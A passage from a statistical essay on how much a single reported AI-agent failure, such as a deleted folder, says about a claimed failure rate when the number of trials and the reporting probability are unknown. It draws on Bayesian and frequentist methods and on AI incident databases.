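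One can also treat the patched agent as a new member of the same product family. Littlewood and Wright (1995), in *A Bayesian Model that Combines Disparate Evidence*, found that even excellent records of earlier products raise confidence in a new one only modestly. The main difficulty is learning how much products in a family differ. This requires records of many products, but a developer usually has a great deal of data about only a few.

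## When the number of trials is unknown

The calculations so far have used a known number of trials, but outsiders usually know only the number of failures. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, calls a count of AI harms "uninterpretable" on its own. If reported harms double in a year, AI systems may be failing more often, more victims may be coming forward, detection may have improved, or twice as many people may be using AI. The count is the same in all four cases, but each needs a different policy.

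Santoro thinks that the number of trials is largely known for self-driving cars, because companies and regulators record the miles driven. An estimated 99% of the largest American companies use software to track job applicants, but nobody counts the individual hiring decisions that AI influences. In hospitals, people would first have to agree on what to count. The denominator could be every output of an AI system, every decision a clinician makes after seeing its advice, or every patient encounter in which a system is active. One hospital stay can trigger hundreds of outputs, so the same harms could give a rate hundreds of times lower per output than per stay.

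Incident catalogues cannot supply the missing number of trials. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) collects failures of AI agents from public disclosures rather than from a sample of agent runs, so its counts partly reflect who publishes. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that evaluators should treat exposure, the amount of opportunity for failure, as part of what they evaluate rather than as a later correction.

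Other papers are more hopeful. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) finds that imperfect public data still allow a meaningful analysis, although it accepts that raw counts mix together reporting, use and harm per use. It notes that epidemiologists also work with populations of unknown size and uneven reporting. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) replaces the missing denominator with a related quantity, which for deepfakes is the number of stars that programmers have given to the main open-source projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. If each star represents about the same amount of use throughout, this number can help show whether harm is growing faster than use, but it cannot give a failure probability per trial because nobody knows how many deepfakes one star represents.

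Even a rough estimate of the number of trials, n, can let a customer learn something about the claimed rate of 1 in 100,000 from one failure. Probability theory shows how rough the estimate can be.

### Averaging over the possible numbers of trials

A Bayesian treats n as one more unknown and gives it a distribution. If w(n) is the probability of n trials, then

P(exactly one failure, given p) = Σ w(n) n p (1 − p)^(n−1),

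where the sum runs over all possible values of n. The Bayes factor is now the ratio of two such averages.

Suppose the customer thinks that the agent has done either 1,000 or 10,000 relevant tasks, with equal probability.

| Trials (n) | Probability of one failure at the claimed rate | Probability of one failure at the rival rate | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.99% | 36.8% | 37 |
| 10,000 | 9.05% | 0.045% | 0.005 |
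| Either, with equal probability | 5.02% | 18.4% | 3.7 |

Suppose 20,000 agents fail at the claimed rate, and half of them do 1,000 tasks and half 10,000. About 99 agents in the first half and 905 in the second will have exactly one failure, or 1,004 in all. Among 20,000 agents that fail at the rival rate, split the same way, the numbers are about 3,680 and 5, or 3,685 in all. Exactly one failure is therefore 3.7 times as common at the rival rate as at the claimed rate, so the Bayes factor is 3.7, not the 18.6 obtained by averaging the two separate Bayes factors.

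The simple average is wrong because it treats the two values of n as equally probable even after the failure. Of the 1,004 agents that fit both the claim and the report, 905 did 10,000 tasks. So if the claim is true, the failure raises the probability that n is 10,000 from 50% to 90%. The correct Bayes factor is the average of 37 and 0.005, weighted by the updated probabilities of about 10% and 90%. If the rival rate is true, the failure instead makes it almost certain that the agent did only 1,000 tasks.

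Replacing n with its average also gives the wrong answer. With exactly 5,500 trials, the Bayes factor is 0.43, which favors the claim, but the correct factor is 3.7, which counts against it. A customer who starts out 99% sure of the claim should end up 96.4% sure. If the customer knew that n was 1,000, their confidence should fall much further, to 73%.

The same customer should now also assign an 87% probability to the agent having done 10,000 tasks. An accident is evidence that a product has been used a lot, but people who hear of one tend to revise only their opinion of the product.

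All of this assumes that the distribution of n is the same whichever rate is true. The assumption fails if customers abandon an agent that loses their files, since a bad agent would then have had fewer trials. The analyst then needs separate distributions of n for the claim and the rival. If the agent would have done 10,000 tasks under the claim but only 1,000 under the rival, the Bayes factor for one failure is 4.1.

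### A smooth distribution for n

A gamma distribution can also describe beliefs about n, with a shape k and a scale t. Its mean is kt, and its standard deviation is the mean divided by √k, so a small k represents a vague idea of n. Treating n as continuous and using the Poisson formula, the probability of one failure is

∫ n p e^(−np) × n^(k−1) e^(−n/t) ÷ (Γ(k) t^k) dn,

where Γ(k) is a constant that makes the distribution add up to 1. The integral has a simple solution:

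P(exactly one failure, given p) = k t p ÷ (1 + tp)^(k+1).

The factor kt is the same for both rates, so it cancels in the ratio:

Bayes factor = (p1/p0) × ((1 + t p0)/(1 + t p1))^(k+1).

When k is 1, the gamma distribution becomes the exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean. If its mean is 10,000 trials, the Bayes factor is 100 × (1.1/11)² = 1. If the number of trials were known to be 10,000, the same failure would favor the claim by 200 to 1.

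| Standard deviation of n | Bayes factor, mean n = 100 | Bayes factor, mean n = 1,000 | Bayes factor, mean n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero (n known) | 91 | 37 | 0.005 |
| 20% of the mean | 90 | 36 | 0.018 |
| 50% of the mean | 88 | 33 | 0.22 |
| 100% of the mean | 83 | 26 | 1.0 |

Uncertainty about n weakens the evidence in every column, but much more when n is large. When n is small, the failure counts strongly against the claim, and uncertainty about n matters little. When n is large, the strong evidence for the claim comes from thousands of tasks without a failure, and a customer who is unsure that those tasks took place cannot rely on them. With a mean of 100,000 trials, the Bayes factor is about 10^−41 if n is known and 0.04 if n is exponentially distributed.

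The exponential distribution with a mean of 10,000 gives about a 10% chance that the agent did fewer than 1,000 tasks, and the rival rate explains a single failure well in that range. Once the failure is reported, the expected number of tasks is about 1,800 if the rival is true and 18,000 if the claim is true. Two people who disagree about the failure rate should therefore also disagree about how many tasks the agent did. Finding out the rough number could settle both disagreements, which the failure alone did not do.

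### A prior under which the failure is no evidence

Suppose the customer has no idea even of the order of magnitude of n. A common way to express this is to make the prior probability of n proportional to 1/n, which gives roughly equal weight to 100–1,000 trials, 1,000–10,000 trials, and so on. The 1/n then cancels the n in the binomial formula, and the probability of one failure is proportional to

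Σ (1/n) × n p (1 − p)^(n−1) = Σ p (1 − p)^(n−1) = 1,

with the sum running over n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. To see why the total is 1, note that p (1 − p)^(n−1) is the probability that the first failure comes on trial n. An agent with any failure rate above zero must fail eventually, so these probabilities add up to 1 whatever p is.

The report is therefore equally probable under every failure rate. The Bayes factor between any two rates is 1, so the customer's beliefs about p do not change. More reported failures would not change them either, because for any number of failures r from 1 upward, the corresponding sum is 1/r, which also does not depend on p.

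This is the mathematical form of Santoro's claim. When failures are rare, the probability of the report depends only on the product np, so a rate of 1 in 1,000 with 1,000 trials fits the report just as well as a rate of 1 in 100,000 with 100,000 trials. The 1/n prior also gives equal probability to ranges of n that span the same ratio, such as 1,000 to 2,000 and 100,000 to 200,000, so neither the report nor the prior favors one explanation over the other.

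Nobody can hold the 1/n prior literally, because its weights (1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on) add up to infinity. Under it, a clean record, with no failures, would favor the claim over the rival by 5 to 3, but no number of failures would favor the rival. This is impossible with a genuine prior because, by Turing's theorem, if some results favor the claim, others must favor the rival. The 1/n prior avoids this requirement only by putting infinite weight on enormous values of n, at which a clean record could not happen.

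### Limits on n

A real customer can rule out some values. The agent has surely done more than a handful of tasks and fewer than the world's computers could have run. If n lies between a lower limit L and an upper limit M, with probability proportional to 1/n inside them, most of the sum cancels and leaves

P(exactly one failure, given p) ∝ (1 − p)^(L−1) − (1 − p)^M.

The table compares this prior with one that makes every whole number between the limits equally probable.

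| Possible numbers of trials | Bayes factor, probability proportional to 1/n | Bayes factor, every n equally probable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1,000 | 60 | 53 |
| 100 to 10,000 | 9.6 | 2.1 |
| 100 to 100,000 | 1.4 | 0.038 |
| 100 to 1,000,000 | 0.91 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 to 1,000,000 | 0.37 | 0.007 |

With the 1/n prior, one failure is fairly good evidence against the claim if the customer can be sure that n is at most 10,000, but almost no evidence if n might be as high as a million. Raising the upper limit beyond a million has almost no further effect, because exactly one failure in more than a million trials would be very improbable under either rate.

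The customer in the right-hand column has in effect assumed heavy use, because if all numbers up to a million are equally probable, there is a 90% chance that n is above 100,000. The single failure therefore favors the claim by 100 to 1. Somebody who chose this prior to represent ignorance would reach a strong conclusion from that choice alone.

Statisticians who estimate animal populations know this problem well. Observers count the animals they can see, and each animal has some unknown probability of being seen. The number of animals then corresponds to n, the probability of seeing one corresponds to p, and the binomial formula is the same. Raftery (1987), in *Inference for the Binomial N Parameter*, proposed a vague prior that is uniform for the probability and proportional to 1/N for the number of animals. After a single count of x animals, the probability of N animals is then

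x ÷ (N(N + 1)), for N equal to x or more,

and the median is twice the count. Harold Jeffreys had reached the same answer for a traveller who sees the number on one bus and wants to guess how many bus lines the town has.

That answer is sensible for animals and buses but absurd for the agent. With one failure, it gives a 50% chance that the agent has done only one task and a 99.9% chance that it has done fewer than 1,000. The problem is the uniform prior for the probability, which has a mean of one half. Observers might see half of the animals in a park, but nobody thinks that the agent destroys data in half of its tasks. Under the 1/n prior, the report doesn't change beliefs about the rate, so it can't correct a bad prior for the rate.

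Raftery also describes a warning that the statistician W. D. Kahn published the same year. An earlier analysis had treated all population sizes up to some maximum as equally probable, and Kahn showed that its results depended crucially on that maximum. The same problem arises for the agent. With a uniform prior for the failure rate and every n up to 10,000 equally probable, the median estimate of the rate after one failure is about 1 in 81. Raising the maximum to a million lowers the estimate to about 1 in 809, even though the customer has learned nothing new about the agent. The estimate would keep falling as the maximum rose.

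According to Raftery, Kahn also pointed out that the prior determines how quickly the probability of very large populations tails off. Raftery replied that the data still matter, because surveys of two kinds of antelope, impala and waterbuck, led to very different estimates under the same prior. However, each survey counted the same population several times, and the variation among those counts carries some information about N that a single failure report lacks.

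### Is 1/n the right form of ignorance?

In *A cautionary note on the discrete uniform prior for the binomial N*, Villa and Walker (2014) object that the 1/N prior has no real justification. They were commenting on the ecologist William Link, who had recommended it over the uniform prior. Kahn had shown that with a beta prior for the probability, whose first parameter is a, and a prior for N proportional to 1/N^c, the posterior is proper (it adds up to 1) whenever a + c is above 1. A uniform prior for the probability has a = 1, so any c above zero gives a proper posterior, and Villa and Walker ask why anyone should choose c = 1 over 2 or 3.

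For the agent, the choice of c determines whether one failure favors the claim or the rival. If n can be any whole number from 1 upward, the Bayes factor for that failure is 0.01 with c = 0 (strongly favoring the claim), 1 with c = 1 (favoring neither) and 60 with c = 2 (strongly favoring the rival).

The usual defense of c = 1 is that it does not depend on the unit used to count trials. A customer with no idea how many tasks the agent has done should also have no idea how many batches of ten it has done, and 1/n is the only power of n that treats both alike. Villa and Walker reply that such arguments about changing scale are meaningless for a quantity that must be a whole number. Their objection is fair when n could be 3 or 4, but it matters much less when n is in the thousands. The value c = 2 expresses a definite belief, since it gives a 61% chance that the agent has done exactly one task.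 So c = 1 reasonably describes total ignorance of scale, but most people know something about how much a product on sale has been used.

The choice of prior would hardly matter with better data. Villa and Walker reanalyzed a survey in which researchers trapped snowshoe hares over six days and caught 68 different animals a total of 145 times. The median estimate of the population was 81.5 with the 1/N prior and 81.0 with the alternative they prefer. The estimates were so close because the recaptures show how easy the hares are to catch.

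Gopalaswamy and Delampady (2016), in *Examining posterior propriety in the Bayesian analysis of capture-recapture models*, criticize ecologists who routinely followed Link's advice. They explain that without recaptures, the data cannot distinguish a large population of elusive animals from a small population of conspicuous ones. Switching to the 1/N prior may produce a distribution that adds up to 1, but not a more informative one. Information about the capture probability has to come from recaptures or another source. A lone incident report is like a sighting with no recapture. To learn about the failure rate from it, the customer needs separate information about n, and even a rough figure for sales or daily users would help more than debating which vague prior to use.

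Raftery's own method of building a prior shows the effect of that information. Wildlife officials may have a better idea of how many animals they will see on a flight than of how many live in the park, so Raftery started with beliefs about the expected count and treated them as independent of the probability of seeing each animal. A support manager at the developer might similarly expect about one complaint of lost data a month without knowing how many tasks customers run. If the manager would expect the same number at any failure rate, a complaint is no evidence about p, for the same reason as under the 1/n prior. Someone who knows even roughly how many tasks customers run would expect more complaints at a higher failure rate, so they cannot treat the expected count as independent of p.

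### When uncertainty about n hardly matters

While n is far below 1/p1, the Bayes factor for a known n stays close to p1/p0, which is 100 in the running example. With 100 trials it is still 91. It changes little because the probability of exactly one failure is close to np when np is small, so doubling n roughly doubles the probability of the report under both rates and barely changes the ratio between those probabilities.

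The customer can put limits on the Bayes factor without a distribution for n, because the factor is a weighted average of the factors for the separate values of n and so lies between the smallest and the largest of them. A customer who knows only that the agent has done between 1 and 100 relevant tasks can be sure the factor is between 91 and 100. If the agent may have done up to 1,000 tasks, the factor is between 37 and 100. But if the range is 1,000 to 10,000 tasks, the limits are 0.005 and 37, so the customer has to consider which values of n are more probable.

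How large n can be before it matters depends on which failure rates the customer takes seriously. For the customer whose gamma prior is equivalent to one failure in 100,000 imaginary trials, the estimate after one failure is 1.98 per 100,000 if n is 1,000 and 1.82 if n is 10,000. If the two values of n are equally probable beforehand, the estimate is 1.84. The Bayes factors for the same two values differ by a factor of about 7,400, because at the rival rate of 1 in 1,000, seeing only one failure is plausible in 1,000 trials but very unlikely in 10,000. The gamma prior gives almost no weight to rates that high, and at the rates it favors, even 10,000 trials would probably produce no failures.

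Engineers often work in this easy region. *Bayesian Inference using Python*, Smith's slides for a 2026 conference on risk assessment, describes a motor-operated valve that failed to open once. Nobody had recorded how many times operators had tried to open it, but the number was known to be between 12 and 40. Smith gave each number in that range the same probability and used the lognormal prior from Kelly and Smith's standby-pump example, which has a mean of 0.003. A simulation then sampled the number of attempts and the failure probability together. The posterior mean was 0.0092, with 90% of the probability between 0.0007 and 0.031.

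With the same prior, exactly 12 demands would give a mean of about 0.012 and exactly 40 would give about 0.008. The missing record therefore changes the estimate by at most about 60%, while the failure itself roughly triples it. The prior mean implies one failure in about 333 demands, so even 40 is a small number. Smith generally advises including uncertainty about the data in the model, even though this makes the estimate less precise, because leaving it out can lead to false conclusions. Here, assuming 26 demands, the middle of the range, would have given 0.0093.

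The same shortcut is riskier with the AI agent, because outsiders may be unsure of n by a factor of 1,000, compared with about three for Smith's engineers. The plausible values of n also often lie on both sides of 1/p1.

### Frequentist bounds

Frequentists call n a *nuisance parameter* because the calculation depends on it but it is not what they want to estimate. In *PHYSTAT Informal Review*, Cousins and Wasserman (2024) discuss ways of dealing with such parameters. A cautious one is to rule out a failure rate only if the test rejects it for every possible value of n. The range of remaining rates covers the true rate at least as often as its confidence level requires, although Wasserman notes that it can be large.

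Suppose the customer knows only that n is between 1,000 and 10,000. The lower confidence limit after one failure is about 0.025/n, which is smallest when n is 10,000. The upper limit is 5.57/n, which is largest when n is 1,000. The safe 95% interval therefore runs from

0.025/10,000 to 5.57/1,000,

or from about 1 in 395,000 to 1 in 180. It contains both the claimed rate and the rival rate. The upper limit is about 2,200 times the lower one, ten times the ratio for a known n, because the doubt about n is itself tenfold.

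The safe p-value is also the largest one in the range. It is 0.095, at 10,000 trials, so the customer cannot reject the claim at the 5% level. If n were known to be 1,000, the p-value would be 0.01 and the customer could reject the claim. If the method used to find the range for n is wrong 1% of the time, adding 0.01 to the p-value restores the guarantee and gives 0.105.

Averaging the p-values looks less wasteful. Particle physicists have faced the same choice, since they calculate the expected number of events by multiplying a physical rate, called the cross section, by the luminosity, which measures how much opportunity for collisions the accelerator has provided. Luminosity corresponds to n. In 1992, Cousins and Virgil Highland proposed averaging over a distribution for it. Cousins recalls that when they wrote their first draft, they did not realize they were combining a Bayesian distribution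 with a frequentist limit until a colleague pointed it out.

The averaged p-value limits false rejections to the stated rate only if n really varies according to the chosen distribution. If n is equally likely to be 1,000 or 9,000, the average p-value after one failure is 0.048, just enough to reject the claim at the 5% level. But if the true n is 9,000, an agent that meets the claim exactly will have at least one failure 8.6% of the time, so the test will wrongly reject the claim more than 5% of the time. Cousins describes one standard physics problem in which averaging matches an exact frequentist test and another in which it can produce false discoveries far more often than stated.

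Another option, known as *profiling*, is to choose for each failure rate the value of n that makes the report most probable. With n between 1,000 and 10,000, the rival rate fits best at 1,000 and the claimed rate at 10,000, and the ratio of the two probabilities is 4.1. Averaging over the same range gives a Bayes factor of 4.3 if the probability of n is proportional to 1/n, and 1.6 if every n is equally probable. Cousins favors reporting both the averaged and the profiled answers, and here both are weak evidence against the claim. If n has no limits, profiling gives a ratio of 1 for any two small failure rates, because each rate p can be paired with an n of about 1/p. Averaging and profiling thus both imply that one failure provides no information about the rate when nothing is known about n.

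An upper or lower limit on the number of trials, n, is often enough to assess the claim. A critic needs only an upper limit, because one failure in at most 5,129 trials is enough to reject a claimed failure rate of 1 in 100,000 at the 5% level. A customer who installed the agent a month ago and gives it at most 100 tasks a day has run at most about 3,100, and so can reject the claim without checking a log. A developer who wants to support the claim needs only a lower limit, because one failure in at least 474,000 trials puts the upper confidence limit on the failure rate below 1 in 100,000.

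The critic's argument holds even if other failures went unnoticed, because the p-value is the probability of one or more failures, but the developer's argument depends on a complete count of failures. The critic's argument has a different weakness, because the 5% guarantee applies to a customer picked before the failure, and the public usually hears about a customer only because that customer's files are gone.

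## How the failure came to be reported

A news story about a deleted folder shows that at least one failure occurred, but it seldom shows that only one did. With few trials, this difference has little effect on belief in the developer's claimed failure rate. With many trials, knowing that exactly one failure occurred can strengthen belief in the claim, while knowing only that at least one occurred can weaken it.

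### Exactly one failure or at least one

The probability of at least one failure in n trials is

1 − (1 − p)^n ≈ 1 − e^(−np).

The table compares the Bayes factors for the two statements, with a rival rate of 1 in 1,000 and a claimed rate of 1 in 100,000.

| Trials (n) | Bayes factor, exactly one failure | Bayes factor, at least one failure | Probability of the rival after "at least one", starting from 1% |
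|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37 | 64 | 39% |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 10.5 | 9.6% |
| 100,000 | practically 0 | 1.6 | 1.6% |
| 1,000,000 | practically 0 | 1.0 | 1.0% |

The rival rate implies about ten failures in 10,000 trials, so it would be strong evidence against that rate if exactly one had occurred. But hearing of a failure only establishes that there was at least one, which doesn't count heavily against the rate because the other nine may have gone unreported.

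As n grows, at least one failure becomes nearly certain at both rates, so the Bayes factor for "at least one" falls towards 1. It never drops below 1, because a higher failure rate always makes at least one failure more probable. A developer therefore cannot cite such a story as support for the claim, however widely customers use the agent.

Learning that exactly one of 5,000 tasks failed slightly favors the claim. Learning only that at least one failed, without knowing whether the other 4,999 went well, counts against it by about 20 to 1.

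A developer's reply that "this was the only case" is thus separate evidence. With 10,000 trials, it would shift the odds towards the claim by a factor of about 2,100, far more than the story shifted them away. That factor applies only if the developer would have known about any other cases.

### The reporting probability

The *reporting probability*, r, is the chance that a failure which occurs is noticed and reported. If r is the same for every failure, each trial produces a report with probability rp, and the expected number of reports is nrp. The earlier formulas then apply to reports, with nr in place of n:

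Bayes factor for exactly one report ≈ (p1/p0) e^(−nr(p1 − p0)).

One report from 100,000 trials with a 1% reporting probability therefore weighs the same as one from 1,000 fully reported trials.

| Reporting probability, with 100,000 trials | Equivalent fully reported trials (nr) | Best-fitting failure rate | Bayes factor for one report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | practically 0 |
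| 10% | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.005 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 37 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 1 in 100 | 91 |

A single report counts more against the claimed failure rate when failures are less likely to be reported. A task without a complaint is evidence of success only if a failure would probably have led to a complaint. If each failure has a 1% chance of being reported, one report suggests about a hundred failures.

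A customer who doesn't know r can treat nr as the unknown number of trials and average over it as before. If n is 100,000 and r could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, with equal weight on each tenfold range, the Bayes factor is 9.6.

Report counts cannot separate the three quantities, because they depend only on the product nrp. Each of these combinations gives one expected report:

| Trials | Reporting probability | Failure rate |
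|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 1% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 100% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 1% | 1 in 100,000 |

The rows also give practically the same probability of two reports, or ten, or none. More reports would make the estimate of the product more precise but would not show which row is right.

A second reporting channel can help estimate the total number of failures, as recaptures do in animal surveys. Suppose the developer's support desk has received reports of 40 deletions and a public forum has received reports of 25, with 5 on both lists. The desk received 5 of the forum's 25, so its reporting probability is about 20% and the total number of deletions is about 200. This assumes that the two channels work independently. In practice the worst losses are more likely to appear on both lists, which makes the estimated total too low. The customer still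 needs n to turn even a correct total into a rate.

### How incidents reach a database

The AI Incident Database relies mainly on news coverage. In *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), Daniel Atherton, one of the database's editors, warns that journalists cover only some incidents and that people submit only some of that coverage. He also attributes part of the recent rise in recorded incidents to closer media scrutiny, which means r has been changing.

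*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* describes a six-stage funnel. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognize it as an AI failure, record it and disclose it. The report then has to be picked up by the database and judged to be within its scope. The reporting probability is the product of the chances at each stage. If each is 50%, 1.6% of failures get through, and if each is 90%, 53% do. The last stages depend on a small group of people. 123 named contributors had supplied 4,932 of the database's 5,866 submissions, mostly by passing on articles they happened to read.

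Editorial rules exclude further cases. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to presume against including model errors confined to testing and malfunctions that cause only ordinary inconvenience. An event also usually doesn't count as near harm if a built-in safeguard stops the system. If an agent tried to delete the wrong folder and its sandbox blocked it, the attempt would probably not appear in the database. The guide warns that the database overrepresents wealthy countries, prominent companies and spectacular events, and that it is not "a comprehensive denominator for risk rates".

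One entry also does not always mean one failure. The framework paper reports a search of the database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The search found 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Of the 12, six concerned individual people, three described safety tests, and three were composite accounts, two of which covered thousands of cases. The paper estimates that the 12 entries represent between about 10,000 and 110,000 harmful conversations.

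Incident databases can also count one event more than once. The OECD's incident monitor automatically groups news articles within a four-day window, so it can record a later article about the same event as a new incident. The researchers found 77 matches in the monitor for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and composite accounts. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as an unsolved problem whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or many.

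The framework paper then estimated exposure and harm separately. Using OpenAI's published figures and data on chatbot use, it estimated that American conversations about suicide or self-harm rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. It also estimated that the number in which the chatbot responded badly rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million. Harm increased by a factor of 1.7, but the failure rate fell from 60% to 33%.

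Between two periods, the number of reports changes by

(change in n) × (change in r) × (change in p).

Entries in the AI Incident Database rose sixfold. Exposure tripled and the failure rate fell by nearly half, so a factor of about 3.6 remains to be explained by changes in reporting and chance. If we count only the cases of individual people, the rise is threefold and the remaining factor is 1.8. Chance could account for much of that, since there were only two such cases in the first year. The estimates are rough because they extend OpenAI's figures to every chatbot. In the paper's simulation, the probability that the failure rate was falling is 59% and the probability that it was rising is 10%, with the rest unclassified.

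Six individual cases out of some 4 million bad responses would imply a reporting probability of about 1 in 670,000. Most of those conversations presumably led to nothing a journalist could have reported, so this is not the chance that a death reaches the news. The value of r depends strongly on what one counts as a failure.

Self-driving cars allow a more direct check, because companies that test them in California must report every collision within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* compared those reports with the AI Incident Database. The companies reported up to 22 collisions a month, while the database never listed more than four incidents a month. The correlation between the two monthly counts was 0.12, and allowing for delays of up to six months raised it no higher than 0.20.

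Some of the mismatch arises because the database also covered crashes outside California and crashes of Teslas under human supervision, and because even a random sample of a few collisions would follow the total only loosely. But inferring trends in failures from trends in entries requires r to be roughly constant, and this comparison doesn't support that assumption.

Developers could fill many of the gaps because they understand their own failures best, but a frank written record of harm can help the people who sue them (McGregor, 2026, *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*). A developer's public silence about further deletions is therefore weak evidence that there were none. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, found in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* that voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare.

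Even a developer willing to report failures will miss some. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Monitors were therefore the first to report at most 62% of the known incidents, and a smaller share of all incidents if some went unnoticed. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, expect gaps even under mandatory reporting, because logs can be inadequate, corrupted or destroyed.

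### Rare stories from a large population

Under Littlewood's law, named after the mathematician J. E. Littlewood, an ordinary person experiences a "miracle" about once a month. The writer Gwern's essay *Littlewood's Law and the Global Media* extends the law to the news. Among 8 billion people, something with a one-in-a-billion chance of happening to each person in a month will happen about eight times a month. The essay quotes the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Frederick Mosteller, who calculated that a coincidence that happens to one person in a million each day would occur 250 times a day in a country of 250 million, or close to 100,000 times a year.

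Popular software produces rare failures in the same way. Paeth and colleagues note that even a small chance of a false answer can affect thousands of people when an application has millions of users. If customers gave the invented agent ten million tasks a day, the claimed rate would imply 100 deletions a day. With a reporting probability of 1 in 1,000, about 36 stories would appear each year, or one every ten days, even if the developer's figure were exactly right. At the rival rate, there would be ten stories a day. Readers would learn almost nothing about the failure rate from the existence of a story, but they could learn a lot from the number of stories if they knew n and r.

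Gwern concludes that selected anecdotes can provide almost no evidence, so people may have to ignore them. This is right only when many such stories would be expected at the claimed rate, as in the last row of the first table. When hardly any would be expected, a single report can be strong evidence. If a developer claimed a failure rate of 1 in a billion and customers had run a million tasks, the expected number of failures would be 0.001, and a report of at least one would favor a rival rate of 1 in 1,000 by about 1,000 to 1. The loss of the Challenger was worldwide news, but it was still strong evidence against the managers' figure because there had been only 25 flights.

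The essay also warns that a large population produces hoaxes and misunderstandings just as steadily. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a false report would appear whether or not the agent had failed. With 1,000 trials and otherwise complete reporting, the probability of hearing at least one report is 5.9% at the claimed rate and 65% at the rival rate, so the Bayes factor drops from 64 to 11. The possibility of a false report matters most when a true one would be very surprising, so a critic of a very low claimed rate should check that the deletion happened before doing any arithmetic.

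### Cases chosen for their outcome

Reporters prefer striking failures. Suppose one deletion in 100 destroys something irreplaceable and has a 10% chance of making the news, while each of the other 99 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The average reporting probability, r, is then about 0.11%, and irreplaceable losses make up 91% of the stories but only 1% of the deletions. The likelihood for the overall failure rate uses the average r, so one story suggests about 900 deletions, of which only about 9 would be irreplaceable losses.

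Newsworthiness may also depend on the failure rate, since editors lose interest in common accidents. With r0 for the reporting probability under the claim and r1 for that under the rival, the Bayes factor for one report becomes

(r1 p1 ÷ r0 p0) × e^(−n(r1 p1 − r0 p0)).

If failures are a hundred times as common at the rival rate as at the claimed rate, but each is a hundredth as likely to make the news, the Bayes factor is 1 and the report does not favor either rate.

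How the customer was chosen matters even more. Suppose 1,000 customers have each given the agent 1,000 tasks, and a reporter interviews one who has lost files. A reader who takes that customer's 1,000 tasks as n gets a Bayes factor of 37. But the reporter would have interviewed whichever customer had lost files. Across all million tasks, at least one failure is practically certain at either rate, so finding an affected customer is no evidence for one rate over the other.

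What remains is the number of deletions that this customer suffered. Given that there was at least one, the probability of exactly one is

np e^(−np) ÷ (1 − e^(−np)),

where n is the customer's own 1,000 tasks. This is 99.5% at the claimed rate and 58% at the rival rate, provided the reporter picked at random among the affected customers. The Bayes factor is 0.58, so the interview mildly favors the claim. A second deletion on the same account would instead favor the rival by 58 to 1, unless something about the account, such as an unusual setting, caused both. If the reporter had looked for the customer with the most deletions, the rival rate would typically have produced one with five or six.

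Testers who search for failures create a similar problem. Stopping at the first failure does not affect the likelihood if the tester discloses the number of trials, n. But if the tester would have searched for as long as necessary and discloses only the failure, the report gives no evidence for one nonzero failure rate over another, because at any rate above zero the tester would eventually find a failure. If the tester had a known limit of M attempts, the likelihood is 1 − (1 − p)^M, the probability of at least one failure in M attempts at failure rate p.

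The same formula applies to many testers. If 100 people each run 1,000 tasks and only those who find a failure publish, M is 100,000. The chance that at least one of them publishes is 63% at the claimed rate and practically 100% at the rival rate, which gives a Bayes factor of 1.6. Someone who read one of these posts without knowing about the testers who published nothing would calculate a factor of 37.

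### Rates calculated just after an accident

People often calculate a failure rate because an accident has just happened. *Inference for extreme values under threshold-based stopping rules* (Barlow, Sherlock and Tawn, 2019) examines this practice in flood planning. In December 2015, the River Lune in northern England reached the highest peak flow on record for any British river. Based on data up to 2014, such a flow was expected less than once in 1,000 years. Including 2015 changed the estimate to about once in 200 years.

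Like testing until the first failure, this habit leaves the likelihood unchanged but biases the estimate. Barlow and colleagues show that in a simple model where analysis begins as soon as a flow exceeds a fixed threshold, the estimated size of a rare flood is always too high on average, by as much as 40% when the threshold is low. Leaving out the flood makes the estimate too low. An estimate made after a disaster can still turn out well. A flood in 1995 had also raised the estimates for the Lune, and they stayed higher in later years.

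Their remedy is to condition on the flood having crossed the threshold and to use only the information in its size. This doesn't work for the agent, because its record contains successes and failures but no sizes. Conditioning on the last task having failed removes the factor p from p (1 − p)^(n−1) and leaves (1 − p)^(n−1), the likelihood of n − 1 successes in a row. The best-fitting failure rate would then be zero, even though the agent had just destroyed somebody's files. It is better to keep the failure in the record and give a range of rates.

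A critic can introduce a larger error by choosing where the count begins. Suppose the agent fails once in 100,000 tasks and the critic counts only the 1,000 tasks around the failure, which gives a p-value of 0.01. If the critic would have chosen whichever stretch contained a failure, the relevant probability is the chance of a failure anywhere in the 100,000 tasks, which is 63% at the claimed rate. Counting from the latest update is legitimate if the critic chose that starting point beforehand.

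The tasks after the accident avoid this problem, because nobody chose them for their outcome. In the next 1,000 tasks, the chance of another failure is 1% at the claimed rate and 63% at the rival rate. A second failure would therefore be strong evidence against the claim, while no failures would favor it by 2.7 to 1. However, publicity may make failures more likely to be reported, as customers check their folders and journalists look for a second victim. Complaints can then rise after a story even if the agent fails no more often.

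## What a deployment log counts as a trial, and how to check it

A developer who logs everything the agent does can count its tasks instead of guessing the number of trials. This *usage count* may still be far too high, because an ordinary log includes tasks in which the agent could not have destroyed anything.

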